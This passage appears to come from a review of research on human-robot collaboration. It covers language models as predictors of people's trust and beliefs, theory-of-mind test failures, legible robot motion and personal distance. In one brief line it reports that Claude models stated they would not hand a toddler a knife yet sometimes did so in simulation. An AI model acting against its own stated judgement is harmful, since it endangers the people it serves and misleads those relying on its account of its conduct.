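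A current model would very probably get that comparison right. The error still matters because the answer reads well and uses the correct figures, so a planner that took only the conclusion would have had no sign that it was wrong. GPT-3.5 also spread its probability over fewer answers than people did, so it underestimated how much they disagree. FLAN-T5 tended to repeat the trust rating that a person gave at the start. When Zhang and Soh reworded the prompt, its error fell from 0.211 to 0.165.

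Zhang and Soh recruited 65 people for the utensil study. One group saw a robot that ignored trust and passed the items in a fixed order, and the other saw a robot that planned with GPT-3.5 as its human model. In the fixed-order group, 21 of 33 people let the robot pass the knife, compared with 9 of 32 in the GPT-3.5 group. The average score was higher in the GPT-3.5 group (−1.88 versus −4.24, p = 0.042). As intended, 18 of the 20 people who saw the robot's deliberate mistake with the scissors then fetched the knife themselves, compared with 1 of the 15 who had seen it pass the scissors properly.

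Seven of the nine people who still let the GPT-3.5 robot pass the knife had judged by the shape of the objects. Five of them had fetched the egg whisk themselves. The planner, whose human model had no information about handles, inferred that they distrusted the robot and would fetch the knife too. These five said that the whisk had a short handle and looked hard for a robot to manage, but the knife's handle resembled the spatula's, and the robot had passed the spatula without trouble. The other two had seen the robot go wrong with the scissors but thought scissors were too different from the other objects for this to matter.

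For safety reasons, the participants answered a video survey and never stood near the arm, so the study measures what people say they would do. It also relies on a prediction of human behavior where the robot needs a fixed rule. Even with the better plan, 28% of people accepted, so a robot that always drops knives should be barred from picking them up, even if it predicts that the person will probably refuse.

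### Does the model know what the person can see?

Psychologists often test theory of mind with a false-belief story. Maxi puts some chocolate in a blue cupboard and leaves, and someone moves it to a green one. A child who understands that beliefs can be wrong will say Maxi will look in the blue cupboard. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kosinski tested GPT-4 on forty such stories, newly written so that it could not have memorised the answers, and that it solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

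In 2023 Ullman made small changes to false-belief stories. In one original, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and the person who finds it expects chocolate. In Ullman's version the bag is transparent, so she can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tests but answered the altered version as if she still held the false belief.

One explanation is that the model had learned the usual pattern of these stories and nothing about minds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that complicates this explanation. Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two small models and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers could recover what the character believed separately from what was true. A model may therefore represent both perspectives and still fail to use the right one in its answer.

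For a robot, the most pressing prediction is whether the person can tell what it is doing. *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tests whether GPT-4 and people agree on how a human observer would perceive a robot's behaviour in 20 situations, four in each of five settings. In one situation, a robot called Fetch has to take a block to a place on its left or a place on its right. It picks up the block and takes one step left. The question is whether the observer would find this legible, meaning that she could tell where the robot was going. A hundred people answered, 20 for each setting, and a statistical test found no difference between their answers and GPT-4's.

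Verma and colleagues then added a sentence to every situation saying that the observer could not see the robot. They also added the answer "can't say", which was now the correct one. GPT-4 got 1 of the 20 right. Its accuracy also fell when they added irrelevant details, such as a label on the robot that told the observer nothing.

Twenty new participants watched a filmed repeat of the Fetch situation. When the robot was blurred so that nobody could see what it did, 75% correctly chose "can't say" and the rest chose "no". GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote that it could not see the robot acting but still got the question about legibility wrong.

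These figures are an imperfect comparison between GPT-4 and people. The participants saw an altered version of only one situation, while GPT-4 had to answer all 20. "No" is also a defensible answer, since a movement that nobody can see does not reveal where the robot is going. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) also mentions a study by Strachan and colleagues in which people failed altered false-belief tasks too.

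Even so, 1 out of 20 is a very poor score on something that matters a lot at close range. Suppose a robot turns its arm to the left to show which cupboard it is about to open, while a person kneeling in front of that cupboard has her back to the robot. A model of her behavior that ignores where she is looking will predict that she will move out of the way.

Newer models do better on altered tests. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested models that work through a problem before they answer, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1. Ullman's examples are public and may be in the training data, so the researchers wrote a new task for each principle behind his changes. The reasoning models coped consistently better with altered stories and reworded prompts than models that answer straight away. De Haan and colleagues think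 reasoning makes the models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and doubt that it gives them a new way of thinking about minds. For someone building a robot, the error rate matters more than this distinction, but the researchers' interpretation is a reason to expect failures in situations the underlying model handles badly.

Other reviews from 2026 are more cautious. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that many open models fail when a task changes trivially, and *Agentic Large Language Models* still calls the performance of frontier models brittle. These findings can all be true, because a model can be much more robust than GPT-3.5 and still not robust enough. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Verma and colleagues' 20 situations on a model newer than theirs. Anyone planning to use a language model to model people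 could easily run the same test with situations from their own kitchen or factory.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

Researchers distinguish *literal* theory of mind (predicting somebody's mental state in words) from *functional* theory of mind (behaving in a way that fits the prediction). Both reviews warn that a model can have the first without the second. Similarly, the Claude models wrote that they should not give a toddler a knife, but sometimes did so in simulation. To measure functional theory of mind, researchers have to give the model a partner and a task.

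Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, built a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which a person and an agent make burgers together in real time. They made two versions of the agent, both running on GPT-4o mini. One had a theory-of-mind module, which regularly reviewed the game so far and wrote a short note about what the person seemed to prefer and how the agent should adapt. For example, it might write that the person usually starts with the most urgent order and prepares the bread first. The other version had no such module.

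Paired with a scripted partner, the agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. Zhang and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but each agent played only ten games and the scores varied widely. The difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

Sixty-eight people then played with both versions. The researchers divided them into four groups by who could send messages: the person, the agent, both or neither. The module had no significant effect on the team's best score in any group. When neither side could send messages, teams averaged 180.8 with the module and 177.2 without it. When only the person could, teams did slightly worse with the module, at 168.5 against 175.6. People still felt that the agent with the module understood them better, although nobody had told them which one it was.

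A likely reason is that people adapt. If the agent keeps preparing beef, its partner will do the lettuce, whether or not the agent has inferred what she prefers. A scripted partner can't adapt this way, which might explain why the module seemed to help more with scripted partners. But a designer should be wary of relying on the person to make up for the robot's mistakes when those mistakes can hurt her. Feeling understood could also be a problem if it leads people to stand closer to the robot or watch it less carefully. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test for that because their experiment was an online game.

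In their study, the teams that could not send messages scored highest, and most people who could send them sent less than one per game. Players said that sending messages added to their workload and that the agent's messages were hard to attend to, so they watched what the agent did instead. As in the tracking experiment with the two keys, the players coordinated mainly by observing each other's actions.

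Saad and colleagues looked more closely at the step from inference to action. In their puzzle, a simulated person walks towards a gem behind locked doors and says something like "Can you get the red key?" If a yellow door is behind the red one, a helpful agent brings both keys. They wrote 20 such scenarios, 12 with incomplete or ambiguous instructions, and had 52 students play the agent in ten scenarios each.

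The students worked out the person's goal 80% of the time. GPT-4o, given nearly the same information, did so 50% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 85% after Saad and colleagues gave it seven worked examples and some extra rules, which the students did not have. The gain shows that the model could make these inferences, but needed guidance for that particular setting.

DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest case of a model that got better at identifying the person's goal but not at choosing actions. The worked examples raised its score for identifying the goal from 60% to 80%, while its score for choosing the best actions stayed at 73.5%. In one scenario it correctly identified that the person needed two red keys, but it fetched only the nearer one because it wrongly concluded that walls blocked the way to the other.

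GPT-4o was hardly better at judging when an instruction was unclear. With the plain prompt, it recognised all 12 unclear instructions but also called the 8 clear ones unclear. A kitchen robot that relied on these judgements would ask for clarification every time. The person in the puzzle was simulated, so the study did not measure how well a team of people and agents would perform.

In the colour-matching game described earlier, Shaji and colleagues used other language models to count how often the agents behaved collaboratively. These counts agreed only moderately with a human annotator's, and the models that collaborated most visibly were not the most successful. When two copies of MiniMax-M2 played together, they often duplicated each other's work and showed the least collaborative behaviour of the three models tested, but succeeded in 96% of sessions. Two copies of Qwen3-Coder did the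 most planning around each other, but succeeded in 50% of sessions and took more than twice as long on average.

Qwen3-Coder's failures show that a developer cannot take a model's statements about its partner as evidence of good teamwork. They don't show that considerate planning is harmful, because the model also tended to forget which tools it had. A third model, GLM-4.6, succeeded in 98% of sessions and then played with 27 people, who mostly enjoyed it and found it helpful. The study ran no significance tests and had no comparison group that played with a less considerate agent, so the effect on human teams is unknown.

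The opposite mismatch, in which a model acts better than it describes, appears in a study with a real robot. For *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) put a rubbish barrel on wheels in a university café for five days. A researcher steered it towards 174 people and recorded how they signalled whether they wanted it to come over. Bu and colleagues then replayed 30 of these encounters to an automatic system. A small classifier detected head turns, and a distance check detected when the robot came within 1.2 metres of someone. The system sent a short clip to a VLM only when these checks were triggered. The VLM then described the person's behaviour and chose whether to approach, leave or keep probing, which meant carrying on and waiting for a clearer sign.

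In 108 clips that began with a turn of the head, the VLM described the behaviour correctly 60% of the time but chose an acceptable action 73% or 74% of the time, depending on the prompt. It could miss a quick glance and still recognise that the person was busy with her lunch. Some of the difference comes from the scoring, because the expert who checked the results counted "keep probing" as correct whenever the scene was ambiguous. The people in the recordings could not react to the VLM's choices, so this study doesn't measure team performance either.

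The system also tried to recognise when it was unsure, by having the VLM analyse each clip five separate times. If the analyses disagreed too much, it kept probing. This happened 22 times, and the expert agreed with the decision in 10 of them. In the other 12, the person had already made her wishes clear enough. Bu and colleagues warn that such disagreement is not a calibrated probability. (A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) In a café the errors do little harm, because people who want to be left alone will look away again if the robot misses the first signal, but someone whose hand is in the path of a robot arm may not get a second chance to signal.

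### From a simulated kitchen to a real one

Some of what these agents do should carry over to a physical kitchen. Inferring from someone's actions that she is making the beef burger is much the same problem there as on a screen. A robot that infers this correctly can leave the pan to her and fetch a plate, which keeps them apart before any safety controller has to act.

Zhang and colleagues designed their game with narrow aisles so that the players had to coordinate to avoid blocking each other. That makes it one of the better simulations for this purpose, but it still leaves out most of what makes physical collisions dangerous. The agent received the exact positions of its partner and every object, as well as what the partner was holding. A real robot has to work these things out from cameras, and a person's body often hides their hands. The players moved only up, down, left or right, so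 the agent did not have to predict how its partner's arms would move. The game deducted 10 points for a missed order but did not penalize getting in the other player's way.

Even there, asking GPT-4o mini for each move would have taken too long, so an ordinary rule-based program controlled the agent. In a 500-step game, the model revised its instructions to that program every 25 steps and its beliefs about the person every 75. Each instruction included a condition so that the agent would not act on old information. For example, it would put out the fire only if something was still burning. Engineers could use the same method on a real robot. The model might propose fetching a pan only if nobody has a hand near it, and fast code with a reliable sensor would check that condition just before the arm moves.

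Of the four requirements, these games mostly test whether an agent knows *what* its partner is doing. They test *where* and *when* only coarsely and do not test *force*. None of the four studies reports how close a person came to a moving robot arm or how often a safety controller had to stop the arm, so good scores in these games are not evidence that people would be safe.

Zhang and Soh concluded from their own results that language models work best as human models at the level of tasks, and that robots need other models for geometry and motion. The two kinds fit together in a simple way. The language model estimates which goal g the person has, and a motion model, trained on recordings of people moving, estimates how likely she is to cross the robot's path if she has that goal:

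p(cross) = Σ p(cross | g) × p(g)

Suppose the language model gives a 70% chance that a guest wants the plate in front of her and a 30% chance that she wants the glass on the far side of the robot's arm. If she crosses the arm's path 10% of the time when reaching for the plate and 90% of the time when reaching for the glass, the overall chance that she crosses it is 34%. A planner that moves the arm only when this chance is below 20% would wait. If the language model is overconfident and gives the plate 95%, the calculated chance falls to 14% and the planner would move the arm, even though the model ranked the plate as the most likely goal both times.

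Most of the tests above would not detect this error, because they score only whether the top answer is right. Before a planner relies on such probabilities, engineers need to check them against what people did in the kitchen or workshop where the robot will operate. Until then, the planner can safely use a prediction to choose a different plate or to wait, because a wrong prediction would only delay dinner. It should not use one to move closer than the safety controller would allow for a person whose intentions are unknown.

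## Making the robot's intention readable from its movement

The person at the table also has to predict the robot. When its arm moves towards two cups that are close together, she has to guess which one it will take before she can reach for the other. People make such guesses easier for each other by exaggerating their movements, one of the coordination smoothers described earlier, and robots can do the same. The robot can then rely somewhat less on its model of the person, because someone who knows where the arm is going can keep out of its way.

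Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties of robot movement. A movement is *legible* if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the part they have seen so far. It is *predictable* if it matches what someone who does know the goal would expect. A predictable movement may not be legible, though roboticists used to assume it would be. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this with handwriting. A diary in its owner's usual scrawl looks as her friends would expect, but they may struggle to read it.

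The properties conflict when two possible goals lie in nearly the same direction. People expect the robot's hand to go straight to its target, but the first part of a straight path could lead to either goal.

### A model of the person watching

To plan a legible movement, the robot needs a model of how an observer guesses its goal. Dragan and her co-authors assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. They write whatever she expects it to keep low, such as the length of its path, as a cost C. If the hand started at S and is now at Q, the probability she gives to a goal G is

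P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−[C(S→Q) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)]) × P(G)

C(S→Q) is the cost of the movement so far. V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to the goal G, and V_G(S) is the lowest cost of getting there from the start S. The bracket is therefore the extra cost of reaching G through Q, and G becomes exponentially less likely as it grows. P(G) is how likely she thought G was before the arm moved.

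Suppose the hand starts at (0, 0) and the cups are at (−0.3, 1) and (0.3, 1), in metres. The cost is ten times the path length, and both cups are equally likely at first. Halfway along the straight path to the left cup, the hand is at (−0.15, 0.5). Passing through that point adds about 15 centimetres to the shortest path to the right cup and nothing to the shortest path to the left cup. The observer therefore gives the left cup a probability of about 82%.

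If the hand swings out to (−0.3, 0.5) instead, the detour adds 4 centimetres to the trip to the left cup and 32 to the trip to the right one. The observer now assigns a probability of about 94% to the left cup, although the detour lengthens the path there by less than 4%.

The legibility of a whole movement is the average probability of the true goal G*, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

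A common choice for the weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. At constant speed, the straight path scores about 0.70 and the exaggerated one about 0.77. A planner can start with the straight path and repeatedly adjust it to raise the score. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that the exaggeration follows from the mathematics and was not programmed in.

These percentages depend heavily on the factor of ten, which sets how surprising the observer finds a detour. With a factor of three, they would be 61% and 70%. An engineer therefore has to fit the factor to people's guesses.

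The model also doesn't limit how much the robot exaggerates its movement. If the hand swings out to (−0.6, 0.5), the modelled probability of the left cup rises to about 99%, but the path is 31% longer and a real observer may conclude that the robot is broken or going somewhere else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient the path can be. They tested seven limits on 297 people who watched a dot move towards one of two goals. People's guesses improved as the limit was relaxed to an intermediate level, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the most exaggerated version were less confident than those who saw the intermediate version, and they believed more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal.

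Obstacles create a more practical danger. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the planner moves the robot's hand much closer to an obstacle than people would expect, because that makes the goal clearer. The obstacle might be a person's elbow, so the safety controller has to check the exaggerated path as well as the direct one.

### Making tea with a legible robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups while the participant collected the ingredients for that colour, so the participant couldn't start until they knew which cup it was reaching for. Everyone did the task with legible, predictable and "functional" movements, in a sequence that varied between participants. The functional movements came from a standard planner that only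 had to find a path to the cup without a collision. All the movements took the same time. Each round had four tea orders, and the main comparison came from the third, in which the cups stood close together and far from the robot.

On that order, people recognised the right cup 33% sooner with legible movement than with predictable movement (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. Functional movement was much worse than either, though the researchers had deliberately picked the least legible of several functional paths. Twelve participants preferred the legible movement.

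Over the whole task, participants lost some of the time they had saved. Fifteen people finished sooner with the legible movement than with the predictable one, but the average difference was not significant (p = 0.27). Videos showed some participants looking back at the arm to check a guess that was already right. On the first order, where the cups stood far apart, legible movement made no difference.

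This is good evidence that legible movement helps people coordinate with a robot, at least when its goal is ambiguous. The evidence on safety is weaker. Participants felt equally safe with the legible and predictable movements, and the study didn't count near misses. Most people also kept working beside the arm during its erratic functional movements. The researchers suspect that being in a laboratory made participants trust the arm too much, so their comfort is weak evidence of how risky it was.

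### Where legible movement helps less

The simplest limit of exaggerated movement is that it can mislead when the table holds more than two objects. Suppose we add a third cup to the worked example, at (−0.9, 1), and all three are equally likely at first. Halfway along the straight path, the observer assigns the correct cup a probability of about 60%. Halfway along the exaggerated path, she assigns it only 44% and the new cup 54%, because the movement that best ruled out the cup on the right also points toward the new cup on the left.

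Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Clutter*, found a similar problem with real robots. Forty people watched Baxter robots reach for objects and guessed the target partway through. With both planners in the study, their guesses were significantly further from the target on a table with 20 objects than on a table with five objects in a row. One planner was an established method. The researchers designed the other, which pulls the hand towards the target and pushes it away from everything else. The new planner did better than the established one on the cluttered table but not on the tidy one, so a test with a few well-spaced objects may not reveal which planner will work in a real kitchen.

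People also differ in how they expect a robot to move. In an online experiment with 432 participants, Dragan and Srinivasa found that people inferred the goal better from legible movements, though the effect was small. The movement that the model called predictable matched people's expectations for a dot and for a human arm, but not for a robot called HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for a bottle, they got five different answers, so no single cost function could describe what all five expected. One thought its hand was so big it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time.

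Formulas for legibility often don't match how well people can guess a robot's goal from its movement. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) compared ten of them in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*. They showed 640 people videos of a robot arm that stopped a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the way to an object, and asked which of three objects it was reaching for. Most of the formulas' scores had correlations of around 0.5 with the share of people who guessed correctly. Several had negative correlations because they also rewarded short paths, although people guess better once they have seen more of the movement. The researchers didn't tune the formulas to their videos, which may have made some look worse than they are.

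A second test, with 102 people, showed the same simulated movements from three angles. People's guesses changed with the angle, but most of the formulas give a movement the same score from every angle. Dragan's score was negatively correlated with people's guesses here, but this is weak evidence against it because the test used only two movements.

A robot working among several people has to choose whose view to plan for. *Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) describes a restaurant robot that plans for the customer it is serving. The planner ignores any part of the path outside her 120-degree field of view and penalises paths that leave it. The paper also mentions earlier research in which tailoring a path to one observer made the goal clearer to her but could make it less clear to others. At a full table, the robot should probably favour whoever is closest to its arm, even if that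 isn't the person it is serving.

Exaggerating a movement does little for someone who already knows the robot's goal. After the tea experiment, Dragan and colleagues showed 16 other people videos of both movements without asking them to work out the goal. About 70% said the predictable movement was closer to what they had expected. Participants in the experiment had tended to say this of the legible movement, apparently because it had made their job easier. Dragan and colleagues suggest using predictable movement when people work close to a robot whose goal is clear, since surprising movements could make them uncomfortable.

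Legible movement may not help a supervisor stop a robot before it makes a mistake. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people watched an arm put coloured shapes into matching holes and pushed it back on course when they thought it was going wrong. Legibility had no significant effect on how accurately they predicted failures. The robot's record mattered more. People failed to correct 11% of the mistakes it was about to make when it was usually wrong, but only 3% when it was usually right. With only ten people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from legible movement, but it suggests that a factory shouldn't count on a supervisor catching errors just because the arm moves legibly.

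Someone who meets a mobile robot in a corridor mainly needs to know which side it will pass on, so the robot may have to signal that instead of its destination. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares robots that signal their destination with robots that signal their passing side, including some that change the signal according to how the person reacts. As the title indicates, the effects depend on both what the robot signals and how distracted the person is.

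### Setting the degree of exaggeration

If exaggeration helps in some scenes and not in others, a planner must be able to adjust it. Recent methods often use diffusion models, which learn from example paths and generate new ones by starting with random noise and removing it step by step.

In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) built a system that controls how clearly a robot's movement reveals its target, on a scale from −1 to 1. They generated many curved paths to each target and scored them with a formula that treats a goal as more likely when the robot's hand is near it and far from the alternatives. They then ranked the paths by score and converted the ranks to numbers on the scale. A setting of 0.5, for example, corresponds to a path more legible than about three-quarters of the examples. One diffusion model draws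 a rough path at the chosen setting, and a second turns it into robot movements.

In simulated reaching tasks, turning the dial changed the score smoothly. At the top setting, the method did about as well as Legibility Diffuser, a 2024 method that aims only for the most legible path. At −1 it generates a path that hides the goal, which Shi and colleagues say might be useful against an adversary. An engineer building a kitchen robot should disable the negative settings. No people took part in the tests, so nobody knows how much sooner a person would recognise the goal at 0.8 than at 0.4.

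*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) presents software that adapts a robot's style of movement to the scene. The software draws an ellipse from the robot's hand towards its goal and treats the scene as ambiguous if another possible goal falls inside. In an ambiguous scene, a small network steers the main diffusion model, which stays unchanged, towards more legible paths. Otherwise, a different network steers it towards efficient ones. The first network learned from the most legible fifth of 200 demonstrations and the second from the most efficient fifth.

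Each method's score combined distance from the wrong object with path efficiency, giving distance more weight when the objects were close together. In ambiguous reaching scenes, the switching method scored 0.58, compared with 0.52 for an ordinary diffusion model and 0.61 for Legibility Diffuser. In unambiguous scenes it scored 0.74, against 0.61 for the ordinary model and 0.43 for Legibility Diffuser. Switching therefore makes motion slightly less clear than Legibility Diffuser does in ambiguous scenes, but it avoids long detours when the target is already obvious. The score measures the path's geometry, not whether people understood the robot's intention, and the researchers leave user studies to future work.

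The method also ran on a real robot arm, where generating a movement took five seconds on average. A person can move a cup in much less time, so the robot would have to check the scene again before moving.

Movement can also show what the robot has inferred about the person. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person and a robot control an arm together, and the arm exaggerates its movement towards the object the robot predicts the person wants. If the prediction is wrong, the person can see the mistake early and correct it. The paper's 15-person study compared this with ordinary shared control on a real arm with a top speed of 5 centimetres per second. At that speed, the one-metre reach in the worked example would take more than 20 seconds. The results may not apply to a robot that moves at a useful speed, because people would have much less time to interpret its movement.

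### What language can add

The simplest way for a robot to reveal its goal is to say it. In the observer model, an announcement changes P(G), the probability of each goal before the arm moves. Suppose the robot says it will take the left cup, and the listener thinks there is a 90% chance this is right. When the arm is halfway along the straight path, she gives the left cup a probability of about 98%. That is higher than with the exaggerated path and no announcement, and the arm doesn't need to make a detour. Dragan and Srinivasa mention that Tellex and colleagues used the same mathematics to generate spoken requests that people would find easy to interpret.

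Speech also reaches people who aren't looking at the robot, and it can convey a reason or a later step, which a reaching movement can't. But speech is slow. "I'm going to take the cup on the left" takes about two seconds to say, and an arm moving at half a metre per second would almost have reached the cup by then. The robot has to either use fewer words or speak before it moves, which delays the task. Constant announcements may also be hard to follow, as players found in the cooking game.

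A language model could help even if the robot says nothing, by estimating which goals the person is likely to consider. In the example with three cups, suppose the one on the far left is dirty and the person knows the robot is fetching clean ones. If she initially gives the dirty cup only a 5% chance, the exaggerated path works again. At the halfway point she gives the correct cup a probability of 84%, compared with 79% on the straight path. A model trained on a lot of text about kitchens is well placed to judge this, but it will be wrong if she hasn't noticed that the cup is dirty.

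For gestures and gaze too, the language model can choose what to point or look at, and a geometric planner can make the signal unambiguous. Dragan and Srinivasa report that their formula also works for pointing. They cropped the head out of their videos of a person reaching so that the person's eyes couldn't influence viewers' guesses. A robot with a head should therefore look at the object it is about to take.

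A robot can also signal its intention with lights, sounds or arrows projected on the floor, though Amirian and colleagues warn that these don't suit every robot or setting. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) compares expressive body movement, lights, text and audio in one experiment. Such comparisons are useful because the tea study tested only movement and left open when a robot should speak or gesture instead.

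A VLM might also judge whether a movement is readable before the robot makes it. GPT-4 failed to account for what an observer can see, but newer models may do better, and this is easy to test. With Wallkotter and colleagues' method, researchers collect people's guesses about a set of videos once and can then compare any number of formulas with those guesses. An engineer could show a VLM the same unfinished movements, ask it to guess the goal, and check whether it misreads the same ones people do. It would need to beat the correlations of around 0.5 that simple formulas achieve. The video must also show the movement from where the person will be, because the robot's own camera may make an ambiguous movement look obvious.

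### When the words and the arm disagree

Suppose the robot says it will take the left cup, but its arm goes straight for the right one. Halfway through the reach, a person who gave the announcement a 90% chance of being true still thinks there is about a 67% chance that the arm is going for the left cup. If the robot had said nothing, she would have given the right cup an 82% chance. The announcement has made her worse at predicting the arm's movement, and she may reach for the right cup just as the arm gets there.

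A robot's words and movement can conflict when different parts of the robot choose them. A language-model planner might announce the left cup but pass only "get the cup" to a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which picks a different cup because it is nearer. The planner might also change the plan after announcing it.

Both parts may instead have the same goal, with the safety filter bending the path. If the arm is going to the left cup but first swings right to avoid somebody's elbow, the listener sees the hand at (0.15, 0.5), where it would also be on a straight path to the right cup. She again gives the left cup a 67% probability, and this time the announcement is correct and has helped her. But she has the same evidence in both cases, so she cannot tell whether to trust the announcement or the arm's movement.

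The calculation assumes that people combine words and movement the way they do in the model, and the tea study gives only indirect support for this. For two of the four orders, participants already knew which cup the robot would fetch. Some still hesitated when the arm moved erratically, and one said she was less confident even though she knew the cup. Others ignored the arm and carried on. Evidently, some people who know the goal, from an announcement or otherwise, still doubt it when the movement looks wrong.

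The language model can word the announcement, but the object's name should come from the goal that the motion controller has accepted, after the safety filter has checked the path. Software can then run the observer model on the final path and look for any stretch where the model gives the wrong goal the highest probability. If it finds one, the robot can take another route or speak before it moves. If the goal changes during the movement, the robot should stop its arm before explaining, because a correction takes a second or two to say and the person may already be reaching.

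## Keeping a suitable distance from people

A robot can make its goal clear and still come closer than people like. The anthropologist Edward T. Hall called the study of such distances proxemics, and in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966) he divided the space around a person into four zones. The intimate zone extends about 45 centimetres from the body, the personal zone to 1.2 metres, and the social zone to about 3.5 metres, with the public zone beyond that. According to *Proxemics* (McCall, 2024), people touch at intimate distance, talk with family and friends at personal distance, deal with acquaintances and strangers at social distance, and address groups at public distance.

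A robot arm that takes a plate from in front of a seated guest has to enter her personal zone and often her intimate zone, so engineers can't bar the robot from these zones entirely. Hall thought the zones varied with culture and from person to person, so he didn't intend them as fixed limits either.

### How close people let robots come

How close people let a robot come has varied widely between experiments. Walters and colleagues found that about 40% of their participants were comfortable with a robot closer than 45 centimetres, perhaps because they did not see it as a social being. When Torta and colleagues had a small humanoid approach older people, the participants stopped it at 1.6 to 1.8 metres.

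Some of the variation comes from where the robot is looking. McCall describes equilibrium theory, which holds that closeness and eye contact both make an encounter feel more intimate, so people who have too much of one reduce the other. Strangers pressed together in a lift, for example, look away from each other. The evidence for the theory is mixed, both in people and with robots. *Human-robot proxemics* (Mumm and Mutlu, 2011) found that people who disliked a robot kept further away when it looked at them, but people who liked it did not. *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction* (Takayama and Pantofaru, 2009) tested 30 people with a robot whose head pointed at either their face or their legs. When it pointed at their face, women wanted more distance and men wanted less. With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance, but both experiments suggest that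 no single way of looking at people will suit everyone.

In the same experiment, people who had experience with pets or robots let the robot come closer, and people with negative attitudes to robots wanted more space when the robot approached them. Oechsner (2025) found, with 48 participants, that the speed and stopping distance people preferred also depended on how dangerous the object in the robot's hand seemed.

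*Cultural differences in how an engagement seeking robot should approach a group of people* reports an online survey of 181 people in China, the United States and Argentina. Participants preferred a robot that stayed out of the intimate zone, but those in China accepted closer approaches than those in the United States. No participant had a robot in front of them. McCall notes that researchers still disagree about whether and why personal space differs between cultures.

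Whether a robot passes in front of people or behind them has a clearer effect on their comfort. Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels, drove past 20 people at 0.35 metres per second while they stood still, and they rated their comfort from 1 to 7. Passes in front averaged 5.5 and passes behind averaged 4.2. Some participants said they could hear the robot and feel the floor shake but could not tell where it was going. With a plain industrial vehicle and 21 other people, the averages were 5.4 and 4.9. A robot working around a table should therefore avoid passing behind the chairs if it has another route.

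Much less is known about fast robots. Song, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Impact of Delivery Robot Speed on Passersby's Perceived Comfort and Safety* that robots in earlier tests went no faster than 3.6 kilometres per hour, while people normally walk at about 5.1. Comfortable distances measured with slow robots may be too short for a delivery robot that keeps up with pedestrians.

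*Comfortable crossing strategies for robots* concludes that when a person and a robot cross paths, predictability affects the person's comfort more than distance does. In its experiments, people were most comfortable when the robot kept straight on or stopped, and less comfortable when it changed direction. A planner that keeps adjusting its path to gain a few more centimetres could therefore make people less comfortable.

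### Comfortable distance and stopping distance

People can be comfortable at distances that are not safe. Even the widest passes in the Pepper experiment left only about 45 centimetres between the robot's side and the person's, but people rated the passes in front fairly well. The separation formula required 0.97 metres in the earlier example, though the figures aren't directly comparable because that example assumed a faster robot and a person walking towards it. Still, participants had no way of knowing the robot's reaction time or braking distance, so their ratings could not have accounted for either.

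If people who know robots let them come closer, a robot that adjusts its distance to its owner's comfort will probably come closer gradually, but its stopping distance will stay the same or grow as its brakes wear. An engineer can let the comfortable distance shrink as the owner gets used to the robot, provided it never replaces the limit in the safety controller.

People sometimes need more distance to feel comfortable than to be safe. A robot parked half a metre behind someone's chair with its motors locked cannot run into them, but they may still dislike having it there. More distance isn't always better, though. In Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt (2006), ten people met a robot in a corridor. They were less comfortable when it entered their intimate zone but considered a very wide detour unnecessary.

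### Turning distances into paths

The most common way to give a planner a sense of personal space is a *cost map*, which makes some parts of the floor more expensive to cross than others. *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (2022) suggests a shape for the costs. When a humanoid robot passed people who were walking, their comfort rose with distance along an upside-down bell curve, steeply at first and then levelling off. Turned the right way up, the curve gives a cost that is highest at the person and fades with distance:

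cost = w × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance to the person, σ sets how far the discomfort spreads, and w sets the weight of that discomfort relative to a longer journey. A full planner adds up such penalties along the whole path, but the closest point is enough to show how it works.

Suppose a robot has to travel 4 metres across a kitchen, and the straight path passes 0.6 metres from someone at the counter. A detour that stays 1.2 metres away is 0.8 metres longer. With σ at 0.6 metres and w at 1 metre, the straight path scores 4.61 and the detour 4.94, so the robot takes the straight path, which has the lower score. If w is 3 metres, the scores are 5.82 and 5.21, so the robot takes the detour. People dislike being passed from behind, so an engineer can make σ larger behind them.

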